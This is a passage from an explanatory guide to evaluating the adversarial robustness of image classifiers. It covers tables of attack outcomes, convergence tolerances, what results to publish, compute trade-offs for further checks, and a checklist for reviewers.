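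They also found that robust accuracy was higher under Square (81.81%) than under AutoAttack, and they regard this as evidence against gradient masking. This evidence is weak for a randomised model, because the randomness may have caused Square to fail.

### A reporting table

One robust accuracy figure combines images on which the search finished with images on which it didn't. A better report lists them separately. Suppose an evaluator attacks 1,000 images with a solver that has stationarity and feasibility tolerances, and gets these results:

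| Outcome | Images | Counts towards robust accuracy? | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction before the attack | 90 | No | None |
| Valid adversarial example | 300 | No | None |
| Adversarial example only outside the budget | 20 | Yes | Search again within the exact budget |
| Survived, with both tolerances met | 530 | Yes | Try other starting points, losses and attacks |
| Survived, at the iteration limit | 60 | Yes | Continue the run |

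The model classifies 910 images correctly before the attack. Subtracting only the 300 with valid adversarial examples leaves 610, for a measured robust accuracy of 61%. The result is unsettled for 80 of those 610 because the attack either exceeded the budget or ran out of iterations. If all 80 were vulnerable, robust accuracy would be 53%.

The true robust accuracy may be below the range of 53% to 61%, because the 530 images that met both tolerances may also have adversarial examples that the search could not reach. If 30 of them did, and all 80 unsettled images were vulnerable, robust accuracy would be 50%. Only a verifier could provide a guaranteed lower bound. Comparing 53% with 61% shows how much of the result depends on searches that the evaluator already knows are unfinished.

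Suppose the evaluator then doubles the iteration limit for the 60 unfinished runs and searches again from the 20 over-budget images. This produces 26 new valid adversarial examples. Of the remaining images, 46 survive with both tolerances met, and 8 have runs that still reach the limit. Robust accuracy falls to 58.4%, or 57.6% if the last 8 images are also vulnerable. The gap between the two figures has shrunk from 8 percentage points to 0.8, but the evaluator has learned nothing new about the original 530 images.

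Sampling error is a separate source of uncertainty. A rate of 61% measured on 1,000 test images has a 95% confidence interval of about ±3 percentage points.

If the solver can stop for other reasons, such as a failed line search, the images on which it does so need their own row. PGD has no tolerances, so the evaluator can choose a threshold for the normalised FOSC score before the run and use it to group the surviving images afterwards.

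### What to publish

Alongside the table, an evaluator should publish:

- **The attack and its settings.** These include the loss, step size, restarts, software library and version, since implementations of the same attack can differ greatly in strength. Cinà and colleagues point out that some attacks restart or tune themselves internally, so the total number of forward and backward passes is a better measure of effort than the number of iterations.
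- **The tolerances and their units.** A feasibility tolerance of 0.01 may apply to one pixel value or to the combined violation of all of them.
- **The distribution of the residuals.** Residuals measure how far each result is from exact stationarity and feasibility. Suppose the stationarity score is 0.001 for the 530 finished images and 0.5 for the 60 at the limit. The mean is about 0.05, which describes neither group. A histogram, or the median with the 95th percentile, would show both.
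- **The share of runs at the iteration limit.** In the example, this is 60 of the 610 surviving images, or about 10%.
- **The effect of doubling the iteration limit.** The report should give the number of additional images that the longer run breaks. For APGD, this means comparing two complete runs.
- **Results for every image.** A file can list each image's outcome, best loss, distance, residuals and stopping reason.

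Carlini and colleagues ask for results per image because different attacks may succeed on different images. The evaluator should count an image as robust only if every attack failed on it. They say that accuracy under the strongest single attack is often close to accuracy under all attacks combined, but Torp and colleagues report an exception. For a defence called MID, tested on celebrity faces, each of AutoAttack's four attacks alone reduced accuracy to between 64.4% and 65.1%, while together they reduced it to 46.4%. On the undefended version of the same network, the four attacks left almost identical accuracies, and combining them made no difference.

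The budget in that test was 0.00001, about 1/400 of one brightness level, so it is surprising that the attacks broke such different images. One possible explanation is that the model's predictions vary at random. Each attack would then succeed on a different set of unstable images, even if its perturbations had little effect. Running the model several times on the unaltered images would test this. Readers could see the problem immediately in a file of per-image results, but not in four average accuracies of about 65%.

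### Weighing the cost against the gain

Some of these checks need far less computation than others. If the attack in the example computes at most 100 gradients per image, it spends up to 61,000 on the 610 survivors. Further checks would require roughly the following:

| Further check | Extra gradients | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Compute a stationarity score for each survivor | 610 | Identifies unfinished searches |
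| Run 100 more iterations on the 80 unsettled images | 8,000 | Lowers robust accuracy by up to 8 points |
| Try ten new starts on 100 of the 530 finished images | 100,000 | Estimates how many of the 530 a restart would break |
| Try ten new starts on all 530 | 530,000 | Breaks any image that those starts can break |

The first two checks are almost always worthwhile, since together they add only about 14% to the original computation on survivors. A random sample can show whether the most compute-intensive check is worth running. If ten new starts break none of 100 randomly chosen images, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the same procedure would break fewer than about 3% of the 530, which is about 16 images, or 1.6 points of robust accuracy. A different loss or attack could still break more, so it is better to try one of those on part of the sample than to run more restarts of the same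 attack. A slower general solver such as PyGRANSO is also more practical to run on a sample.

The amount of convergence evidence in a report should depend on its claim. If an attack reduces accuracy to 0% with valid adversarial examples, the report doesn't need to show that the attack converged. A claim that one defence beats another by half a percentage point needs much more evidence, because a few unfinished searches could reverse their ranking.

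### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can start with questions that need only the published results and move on to those that require new experiments:

1. **What does the paper claim?** It should state the norm, the perturbation budget and what the attacker knows, and the attack should cover the complete model, including any preprocessing.
2. **Are the successes valid?** Each one should respect the exact budget and still fool the model after any rounding.
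3. **Do the attacks rank in the expected order?** Iterative attacks should beat single-step ones, larger budgets should lower accuracy, and attacks with full access should beat transfer and gradient-free attacks on almost every image.
4. **Did the search finish?** The paper should report how many survivors reached the iteration limit, how large their residuals were and what happened when the evaluator doubled the limit.
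5. **Could a finished search have missed something?** Other losses, starting points and kinds of attack should give similar results, and at least one attack should take account of how the defence works.
6. **Can someone else check the result?** This requires the code, the trained model and the results for each image.

The order of the questions matters because a bad answer to an early one can make the later ones irrelevant. For the model of Habibi and colleagues, the problem arises at the third question, because the transfer attack beat AutoAttack. Low residuals for the surviving images would not fix this, so a reviewer should ask for a stronger attack before asking for longer runs.

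The last question matters most to later researchers. When Athalye and colleagues tested the nine defences from ICLR 2018, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that one paper re-evaluated existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones.
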